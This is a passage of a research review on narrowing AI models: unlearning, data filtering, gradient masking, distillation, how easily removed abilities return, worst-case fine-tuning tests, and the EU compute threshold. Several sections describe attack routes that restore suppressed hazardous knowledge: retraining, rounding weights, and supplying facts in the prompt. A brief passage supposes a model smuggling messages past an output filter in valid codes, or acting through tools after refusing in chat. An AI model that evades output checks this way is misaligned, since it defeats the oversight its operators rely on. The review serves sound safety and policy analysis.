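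| UNDO, α = 0.25, Gemma 2 on WMDP | 0.015% of the pretraining data | More resistant, with some loss of general knowledge |

These figures exclude the computation used to train the original model and to run the teacher. Running a model takes roughly a third as much computation as training it on the same text, so a teacher of the same size would raise the 60% to 80% to between about 80% and 107%. The saving over filtering would then be mainly in the labelling.

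The last row shows the only test on a model trained for general use, the two-billion-weight Gemma 2. UNDO slowed the return of biology and cybersecurity knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by about five points. It balanced resistance to relearning with general ability no better than other methods did. With α = 0.35, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 37% even after repair, and with α = 0.6 it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

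Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens of distillation, while Gemma 2 had trained on two trillion. If a large model needed the same share of its original training as in the Korean experiment (35%), the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as they used. They expect large developers could afford this, but nobody has shown that the method works at that size.

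These costs arise because the student has to keep almost everything the general model could do. A company that needs only a headline classifier could train a much smaller network from random weights, using the class names its teacher assigns. This would probably cost far less than repairing a damaged 32-billion-weight model, and the student would start with none of the parent's knowledge. But it would have to learn enough English to read the headlines, and some narrow skills depend on broader training, as Michaud and colleagues showed with their puzzles. Discarding the parent's weights becomes more practical as the job gets smaller.

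## Do abilities stay away if the model never learned them?

If a developer removes all text on a subject before pretraining, the model has no hidden knowledge of that subject to reactivate, so anyone who wants the ability has to teach it. Estimates of how much teaching this takes vary widely. In one study, retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology still did not fully teach filtered models the subject. In another, a filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens. These results conflict less than they seem to, because filtered models that had reached this point in the second study still answered medical questions poorly.

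### Filtering out hazardous biology

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion weights. Its filter has two stages. The first counts words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to go on to the second stage. There, a small classifier trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text determines which of the remaining documents to drop. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

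The researchers trained each model first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialised material. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter used the classifier in the second phase and dropped 4.96% of documents there. The researchers repeated some documents for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

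Filtering did not measurably harm general abilities. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on MMLU subjects outside biology, and on tests of physical common sense, reading and everyday situations. But the models were fairly weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

A score of 50% on that test can also reflect little knowledge of the subject, because the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They made two stricter versions. The first dropped the questions that three other models could all guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. The second presented each answer separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. The filtered models scored at chance on the second version.

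In the retraining test, the researchers trained the models on two passes through the hazardous biology documents, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the test four times, updating all the weights in two runs and training adapters in the other two. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best methods applied after pretraining. Retraining on Wikipedia text didn't raise their hazardous knowledge at all, since unrelated text can't supply facts that a model never learned. It can remove a suppression, though, and it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting), which had scored best among the unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared.

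All four runs used the same learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that whether abilities recovered depended on this setting, so the filtered models might have learned more at other rates. The researchers behind these runs say that other attacks would probably work better. They also point out that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because each run took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands.

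They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Getting text is less of an obstacle for ordinary off-task abilities, such as medicine or programming, because anyone can download plenty of it.

The researchers also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training data, thinking this would make the model harder to teach than if it had simply never learned the subject. The model learned slightly more slowly in retraining, but the false documents often raised its test scores before retraining. The researchers suspect that text that resembled biology helped the model guess.

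### When the prompt supplies the facts

As the argument about ununlearning predicts, filtering doesn't stop a model from using text in its prompt. The researchers tested this by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asking each with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text from any source. But retraining removed the disruption. None of the defences in the study, alone or combined, withstood retraining followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

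A company that keeps its model's weights private could make use of this weakness by giving all users the same model but only trusted users a database of specialist papers.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter throws away whole documents because of a few sentences, and it misses isolated sentences in documents about something else. Even a few missed sentences can teach a model something. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training data.

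Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter tokens instead of documents. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. If m_t is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other, the model minimises

L = −Σ (1 − m_t) · log p(x_t | earlier tokens)

Loss masking gives the model no training signal for predicting medical tokens. In "The nurse parked her car and inserted the catheter", the model isn't trained to predict "inserted the catheter", but it still learns from the rest. A stricter version, called removal, also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

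Rathi and Radford first labelled tokens using a tool that splits a larger model's activations into features with recognisable meanings. They found about 600 medical features and marked tokens as medical if they strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes less compute, made of two small models, one reading forwards and one backwards. It needs context from both sides because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or computing.

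They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

At 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Both figures grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure is probably rough. If training computation grows with the square of model size, as it does when training data grow in proportion to the model, the smallest model used about 1/900 as much as the largest. Estimating a 7,000-fold slowdown would then require extending the trend below the smallest model trained.

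The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. Token filtering also reduced the correctness of their written answers to common health questions at least tenfold, and one model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Filtering looks less effective once models are retrained. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to catch up with the unfiltered model on medical papers, but a model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Larger models also needed a smaller share of their original computation to catch up, whether they were filtered or treated with RMU. Scale therefore made filtering more effective before retraining, but not more durable by this measure.

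### What happens when labels are wrong?

No classifier catches everything. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold, which removed nearly all medical tokens and many harmless ones. Large enough models could still learn other subjects from what was left, though the aggressive filtering lowered performance in general.

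The labels don't have to be very detailed. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as one trained on token labels. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels could also become more accurate than the weak one, but a strong document classifier trained on a weak document classifier's labels ended up worse than the weak one.

It is unclear whether this tolerance will last as models grow. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Their models were too small to test this.

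### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another way to deal with missed text is to control where in the network the model stores what it learns. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that multiplies the training signal by a mask, which depends on the text:

change in weights = −η · mask(x) · gradient(x)

Here η is the learning rate, and each weight's change is multiplied by its own entry in the mask. Suppose a model has two weights, the second reserved for biology, and a biology article would normally change them by 0.3 and 0.8. With the mask (0, 1), the changes are 0 and 0.8. After training, the developer sets the second weight to zero.

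The early version masked signals passing through the activations. In a forum discussion of *Gradient Routing*, its developers acknowledged that this had badly hurt a small story-writing model, and expected masks on the weights themselves to do better. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, built such a version, called selective gradient masking. It treats three groups of text differently:

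| Text | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Changes only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as wanted | Changes only the other weights, with the reserved ones set to zero |
| Unlabelled | Changes any weights |

The second rule trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. In the main experiment, these weights made up one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other hidden units in each layer.

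The third group contains the text that a classifier missed. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject mostly changes those weights too, even though nothing forces it to. Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes into the rest of the network:

leakage = tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / unlabelled tokens on the unwanted subject

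Researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, leaving a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore 965,000 out of 144 million tokens, or 0.7%. A filter that missed the same stories would have had a leakage of 100%. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

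A second experiment used English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The models had 254 million weights and trained on 3.7 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues then retrained them on an equal mix of biology and other articles until they predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied to an ordinary model | 13 million |
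| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Recovering the ability after RMU therefore took about 15% as much training as it did in the filtered models. The filtered models needed about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had read in all its training, so they were close to learning the subject from scratch.

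Part of the gradient-masked model's resistance to learning biology came from its being slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, the two learned biology at about the same rate. Gradient masking also slowed general learning by about 6%. Its advantage is that one training run produces two models, one without the reserved weights and one that keeps them and retains its biology knowledge. A developer could offer the second model to medical researchers, but would have to guard the reserved weights closely. Anyone who obtained them could put them back into the first model without retraining it, as with a deleted adapter.

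### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out documents on a subject and used some of them to make the subject harder to learn later. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical twentieth. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between repaired most of the general damage. The extra steps added about 2% to the computation.

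They compared this with document filtering, token filtering, and document filtering followed by RMU. The table gives results for models with about one billion weights. The two middle columns show the change in prediction error relative to an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

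| Method | General text | Correct answers to medical questions | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering and RMU | +0.06 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| DETER | +0.01 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Retraining the largest model took about 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with filtering alone. That ratio is imprecise because each retraining step used 40,960 tokens, so filtering alone lasted only about two and a half steps, compared with about 51 for DETER. Half a step more or less for filtering would change the ratio to 17 or 25. The trend with model size is more convincing. From the smallest model to the largest, the tokens needed rose from 0.39 to 2.09 million with DETER but fell slightly with filtering alone, from 0.13 to 0.10 million.

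DETER combines missing knowledge with suppression. Filtering raised the error on medical papers by only 0.21, while DETER raised it by 8.04, far more than a lack of medical knowledge would explain. Retraining therefore has to undo the suppression as well as teach the subject. RMU raised the error by 4.05, but that increase disappeared within a few steps of retraining, so suppression built up during pretraining seems harder to reverse.

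The way an ability is suppressed during pretraining can affect how easily it returns. Training programs use running averages of past gradients to guide the next step. When Glarou and Jaggi shared these averages between ordinary training and suppression, the models appeared to have far less medical knowledge, but nearly all the additional error vanished in the first few steps of retraining. Sharing also harmed the models' performance in biology much more, so Glarou and Jaggi kept the averages separate.

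Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining the largest models up to 16 million tokens. By then, the DETER models still answered medical questions worse than the document-filtered models, but they were no better protected than the token-filtered ones. DETER's advantage over a good token filter may therefore be temporary. Glarou and Jaggi didn't test DETER and token filtering together, and they pretrained each model only once.

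### Why do the estimates differ so much?

Two and a half training steps are too few for a filtered model to learn medicine, so it probably closed the gap of 0.21 by learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers from a few batches of them. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, with no special emphasis on research papers, and got no further training on papers for the comparison.

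Glarou and Jaggi's own tests support this reading. The tests measured how well models with 521 million weights answered medical questions when they caught up on medical papers. The figures are again increases in error relative to the unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens of papers | Medical questions before | Medical questions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
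| Document filtering and RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

An increase of 1.37 means the filtered model gave each token of a correct answer about a quarter of the probability the unfiltered model did. After retraining it gave about a fifth, which is slightly worse. Some of that decline may come from training on papers instead of questions, since answers on other subjects also worsened a little. But there is no sign that the model gained medical knowledge. RMU's error fell almost to the level of plain filtering, as we'd expect if retraining removed the suppression and taught the model little else.

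The three studies that counted tokens for filtered models also differ in several other ways:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | Hazardous biology | Biology | Medicine |
| Model size | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 3.7 billion | About 21 billion |
| Measure | Test questions | Error on biology articles | Error on medical papers |
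| End of the test | Fixed amount of retraining | Unfiltered model's error | Unfiltered model's error |
| Result for filtering | Still resistant after 305 million tokens | Level after 85 to 92 million | Level after 0.10 million |

The Wikipedia experiment helps separate these differences. It also measured prediction error, but its filtered models needed hundreds of times more text than Glarou and Jaggi's did. Its unfiltered model had already learned to predict the kind of article used in the test, so a filtered model couldn't catch up by learning the style. Prediction error can therefore be a demanding measure when the unfiltered model also knows the style.

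Model size probably doesn't explain the greater durability in *Deep Ignorance*, because larger models usually need fewer examples to learn. The choice of subject may matter more. Medicine is broad and overlaps with biology, so a filtered model can learn a good deal about it from the remaining text. Hazardous biology is narrower and depends more on particular facts. The attacks also differed in strength, since Glarou and Jaggi searched for the learning rate that let each model catch up soonest.

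A decisive test would start with filtered and unfiltered models of several sizes, trained on otherwise identical data. Researchers would retrain both models in each pair on the same text, so that both learned its style, and search for the best learning rate for each. They would track prediction error, multiple-choice scores and written answers, with separate scores for facts that the retraining text contains and facts it leaves out. They would also need to keep retraining until the filtered model had closed most of the gap. *Deep Ignorance* stopped after a fixed amount of retraining, so it gives only a lower limit on how much is needed to restore the abilities under one kind of attack.

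Until someone runs that test, the 0.10 million token figure is weak evidence that filtered knowledge is easy to restore. The evidence that it stays away is better, but it comes from small or undertrained models and mostly from multiple-choice questions.

### Can filtering remove reasoning?

Filtering requires a developer to recognise the text that teaches an ability. This is easier for facts, but it is also possible for some skills. The experiments that kept Korean, Spanish and multiplication out of small models worked because text in those languages and problems with a multiplication sign are easy to find. Computer code is also easy to recognise, so filtering might keep out much of a model's programming ability, although none of these studies tried it.

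Reasoning appears in too many kinds of documents to filter out. Proofs, court judgments, repair manuals and reports on why a football team changed its formation all contain chains of inference. Removing only the proofs would leave many other documents from which a model could learn to reason, and removing every document that contains reasoning would leave too little text to train a useful model.

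Rathi and Radford describe a related weakness in their method. Their classifier finds tokens about medicine, but the ideal filter would find tokens that make the model better at medicine, and some of those may not be about medicine. They suggest filtering by each text's estimated influence on an ability instead. For reasoning, that influence is probably spread so widely that no small part of the data accounts for most of it.

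Filtering has also worked poorly against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* found that models other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content didn't consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. A few examples in a prompt could also bring out the unwanted behaviour. The paper suggests that filtering works less well here because a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful task, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data.

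A developer who wants a headline classifier without general reasoning therefore can't get one by filtering an ordinary training set.

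## When does a narrowed model count as a less capable system?

Whether a narrowed model counts as a less capable system depends on what its users can do to it, how much they can spend, and how the developer narrowed it. A clerk who types into a web page may only ever get headline categories from a classifier, while a programmer who has its weights may restore much of what the original model could do. European regulators mostly use a simpler measure, the amount of computation used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to changes in ability.

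### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not take the form of a single agent with broad goals. Developers could instead build a growing collection of services that each do one kind of task, including developing new services. A service is bounded when its purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects are all limited.

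Drexler's main example of a bounded service is translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the text. A good translator may need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but he saw no danger in this as long as the system applies the knowledge only to translating. A bounded service can therefore run on a very knowledgeable system.

Drexler also made the stronger claim that abilities far from a system's task, such as the ability to steer a vehicle in the case of a translation system, would be "reliably absent". He argued that off-task abilities use computation, so a developer who optimises for cost will remove them, just as the designers of a race car leave no room for a load of passengers.

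A service built on a general language model can fit Drexler's definition of a bounded service and still contradict this prediction. Because someone has already paid for all the model's abilities in pretraining, the cheapest way to get a translator is to prompt or fine-tune the existing model, and removing its other abilities costs extra. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that he had envisioned specialised systems, but that with language models, one general technology turned out to be able to translate, answer medical questions and write code. He describes their knowledge as "retargetable" and their focus on a task as "flawed, but bounded".

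The cost argument still partly holds when a developer wants a model that is cheap to run. Ghita and colleagues' smallest headline classifier, for example, lost nearly all its measured general knowledge. Drexler adds that a developer can set the price of computation above the market price to shape the system. That could mean pruning a model further than the budget requires. Fine-tuning alone doesn't shrink the model, so it creates no such pressure to drop general abilities.

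### Three views of a narrowed model

Suppose a company makes a medical-coding assistant from a general model and sells it to hospitals. The assistant assigns standard codes to the diagnoses in a doctor's notes, such as E11.9 for type 2 diabetes without complications. Its off-task abilities might include writing software and answering questions about dangerous viruses.

One view is that a narrowed model is simply the original general model with a removable restriction. The best argument for this view is that removing the restriction can take very little work. Retraining on ten texts can reverse most of the effect of unlearning, and deleting a separate adapter restores the original model exactly. If someone can lift a restriction in an afternoon, a safety assessment should cover all the abilities it blocks.

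But that person needs the right access, and a hospital clerk who can only type into a text box can't delete an adapter. The view also doesn't hold for every model. The fresh network that Lee and colleagues distilled without Korean had no restriction to remove.

A second view makes capability relative to access and budget. It can be written as

C(M, a, b) = max score(p(M)), over all procedures p that access a allows and that cost at most b

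where M is the model, and a procedure might be a prompt or a training run. Suppose the assistant solves 5% of a set of programming problems when asked plainly, 20% with the best prompt and 60% after a day of retraining. Its capability is 20% for a clerk who finds that prompt and 60% for someone with the weights and a day to spare.

This explains how a service can be limited while the weights behind it are not. It also fits parts of European law. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists factors that can influence a model's systemic risk under the AI Act, including its access to tools, how the developer distributes it, and whether users can remove its safeguards. The article also describes Anthropic's plan to restrict its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to reduce misuse in cybercrime, which would change who can use the model's abilities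 without changing the model.

Nobody can try every procedure, so a test gives only a lower limit on C. Access can also change, since the company may later add web search or a thief may copy the weights. *Deep Ignorance* opens with a warning from the International AI Safety Report that publishing the weights is irreversible, because nobody can recall every copy. A claim that a service is bounded should therefore state the access it assumes, and should lapse when that access widens.

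On a third view, a model that has truly lost an ability, or never had it, is a different system. Even someone with the weights would have to teach it that ability nearly from scratch. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may also be easier to understand and verify, and that relying on many narrow tools may reduce the risk of losing control, because an AI system needs a wide range of skills to operate autonomously in the world. These benefits are much less secure if the missing skills are only suppressed.

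But a model that lacks an ability may still be able to acquire it. Models pretrained without hazardous biology could use that information when it was given in the prompt. The medical-coding assistant also needs a good deal of medical knowledge to do its job, so its developer can't leave out disease in general. At most, the developer could hope to leave out a narrower subject, such as methods for making viruses more dangerous.

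The access view seems the most useful of the three because it covers the other two as special cases. A narrowed model is still its parent, with a removable restriction, to anyone who can restore the lost abilities with little effort. It is a different system if restoring them takes everyone about as much effort as teaching them to a new model.

### One assistant under four kinds of access

If users can only prompt the assistant, how well its limits hold depends heavily on how the company made it. Lei and colleagues found that a system prompt gave some models little protection against disguised questions. Fine-tuning can restrict a model more firmly. After fine-tuning, mT5 answered "True" to requests for a German translation.

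The operator of a medical-coding assistant can also use ordinary software to check each output against the list of valid codes and discard everything else, a control that a general chatbot lacks. A clerk who asks for a computer program gets nothing, even if the model wrote one. A cooperative model could in principle spell out a message in valid codes, but someone would first have to get it to do this while seeing only outputs that pass the filter. Drexler favours controls like this at a system's boundaries because they work even when nobody understands what happens inside.

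Tools weaken this control because, if the assistant can search the web and query the hospital's database, it can act before it produces any final output for the software to check. A model that refuses a request in chat may also still carry it out through tool calls. Tools also weaken the view that a model without an ability is a different system, because a model that never read about a virus in training can look it up.

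With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them. The provider can inspect the data and test the result, but these checks are unusually hard for a medical product because ten general biology papers would look normal in a hospital's upload. A provider that rejected them might also turn away customers with good reasons for using them.

A user who has the full weights can remove the system prompt and the output check. They can also retrain the model, round its weights, or average them with the parent model's. The only remaining limit on the model's abilities is the knowledge missing from its weights, and retraining may supply that too.

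The table estimates how much of an off-task ability a determined user could get back. Nobody has run these tests on a medical-coding assistant, so the entries are based on results from other models, many of them small. Cells marked "inferred" lack direct evidence even from those models. The column for fine-tuning services assumes the provider accepts the user's data.

| Narrowing method | Prompts only | Prompts with tools | Fine-tuning service | Full weights |
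|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Often most of it, depending on the model | Inferred: at least as much | Inferred: nearly all | All, because the user can leave out the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Part, in some tests | Inferred: part or more | Most facts, with less evidence for complex skills | Often most, including by averaging with the parent |
| Unlearning | Part | Inferred: more, unless unlearning blocks the use of supplied text | Most, from a few related texts | Most, sometimes by rounding alone |
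| Pruning to half size | Inferred: little beyond what the model still shows | Inferred: some facts, through search | Part | Part after short training, most after long training |
| Pruning to under a fifth | Inferred: very little | Inferred: a few facts, if the model can still use them | Inferred: little on a small budget | Some, after billions of tokens |
| Distillation into a fresh network | Inferred: very little | Inferred: facts found through search | Little from short training, in small models | Little from short training, in small models |
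| Data filtering | Tasks for which the user pastes in the facts | Inferred: tasks for which search finds the facts | Little in the longest test | Little from retraining alone, more if the prompt also supplies facts |

Every cell under "tools" is an inference. In the closest experiments, researchers pasted the missing text into the prompt, so the results show that a model can use the text but leave untested whether it would find the text on its own. This is a serious gap in the evidence because an assistant that can search and act is more useful to a hospital than one that can't, which gives companies a strong reason to sell one.

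### Does recovery matter when the parent is public?

When a company lightly fine-tunes a public model into, say, a medical-coding assistant and releases the result as a file, the possibility of recovering the parent's abilities adds little risk. Anyone who wants those abilities can download the parent, which is easier than restoring them in the assistant.

If a company keeps a general model's weights private but releases a narrowed version, others may be able to recover abilities that the company meant to withhold.

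It also fails when the narrowed model has something the parent lacks. The hospital's assistant may be able to open patient records and submit bills. An intruder who gets it to write and run programs can do so inside the hospital's network, which a copy of the parent on a laptop doesn't allow. The addition can also be a skill. Abro and Tahir's average of a medical model and its parent, for instance, was good at both medical questions and school mathematics, which neither original model was.

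An ability can return when no one involved could have used the parent model instead. For example, a user who rounds an unlearned model's weights to save memory may unintentionally restore text the model was meant to forget. A mistaken belief about a model's limits can also do harm even if no ability returns. A hospital that thinks its assistant can't give treatment advice may skip checks it would have required for the parent.

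### Worst-case fine-tuning tests

OpenAI had to weigh a similar argument before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how capable the most skilled attacker might make gpt-oss. They fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

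For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats, gave the model web access, and trained it on the tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, a private-weight model that was itself below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy.

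OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues say the release might increase biological capabilities slightly, and that their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

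These tests concern a general model, but the method also suits narrowed ones. A tester could train both the medical-coding assistant and its parent on hazardous biology and give both web access. If they reached the same level, the narrowing would have given no protection against an attacker with those resources. Combining training with web access matters because retraining and supplied facts together defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*.

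A low score is more reassuring after a strong attempt to raise it, and OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers. But this is only the best result that one developer got in 2025, and the same developer decided to release the model. The comparison with other open models also lets small advances add up to a large one, because each release can pass if it is only slightly more capable than the last.

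### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A hospital supplier that fine-tunes someone else's model needs to know whether it has become a provider too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question, and WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists health technology among the sectors where it matters most.

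The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission compares amounts of computation:

training compute of the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a company fine-tuning an eight-billion-weight model could use almost 700 billion tokens before reaching the lower threshold.

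According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, which is meant to spare companies that build on existing models. Companies whose fine-tuning exceeds it must document only their changes and new training data. The threshold applies only to modifications by other companies. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result always counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

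Under the rule, the medical-coding assistant in effect still counts as the same model as its parent, and the parent's provider keeps its duties. This is close to the view that narrowing is a restriction that can be removed, but the Commission adopted the rule to limit paperwork, not because of evidence about whether general abilities return.

A model made only to transcribe speech lacks generality, so it isn't a general-purpose model even if its training used more than the usual threshold of 10²³ operations, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It is less clear how this applies to a general model that a company has narrowed to one task. The FAQ refers to models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it doesn't specify whether a tester should judge this before or after retraining the model to restore its other abilities. A model fine-tuned for medical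 coding could count as narrow before that retraining and as general afterward.

The Act classifies finished AI systems differently, by their intended purpose. Under draft guidance from May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the system in its instructions and sales material. A provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, has to treat it as high-risk. This is a reasonable way to regulate how a system is used, but a declared purpose is not evidence that the system can't do other things.

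Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating general-purpose models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

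### Does compute track changes in ability?

Computation is a poor measure when abilities can be restored with little retraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion tokens, so a threshold of one third would be about 183 billion. The longest retraining attack used 305 million, about one six-hundredth of that threshold. It targeted filtered models, which are among the hardest to restore. Restoring an unlearned model can take a far smaller share.

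A model can lose much of its ability with almost no training. Pruning Qwen3-32B to half its size removed most of its measured general knowledge before any retraining. Adding web search also changes what a model can do, and it requires no training.

Narrowing a model durably can take a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues used 35% of the original pretraining data to make their models partly resistant to relearning Korean. Those models were far too small for the European rules to apply, but the same proportion in a large model would cross the threshold. A company that made a large model lastingly less capable could therefore become the provider of a new model. Restoring every missing ability with ten texts would take too little computation to have that effect.

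The rule has a reasonable defence, since it determines which company does the paperwork and computation is easier to count than ability. The European Commission also says that each case needs its own assessment, so a modification that restores a dangerous ability with little computation could still count as a significant change. But the Commission states in the FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third, and a company below that line will probably not check whether its modification counts for other reasons.

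The original provider is then mainly responsible for any foreseeable recovery of general abilities. If its model has systemic risk, the provider must run adversarial tests and reduce the risks it finds, and it could include recovery from narrowed versions in those tests. Providers of other general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties but no comparable duty to test. A supplier could therefore narrow such a model for hospitals and advertise its limits, and these model rules would not require anyone to test whether retraining restores the removed abilities.

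Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller share of their original computation to recover. If that holds for commercial models, the gap between a threshold fixed at one third and the share needed for recovery will also widen as models grow.
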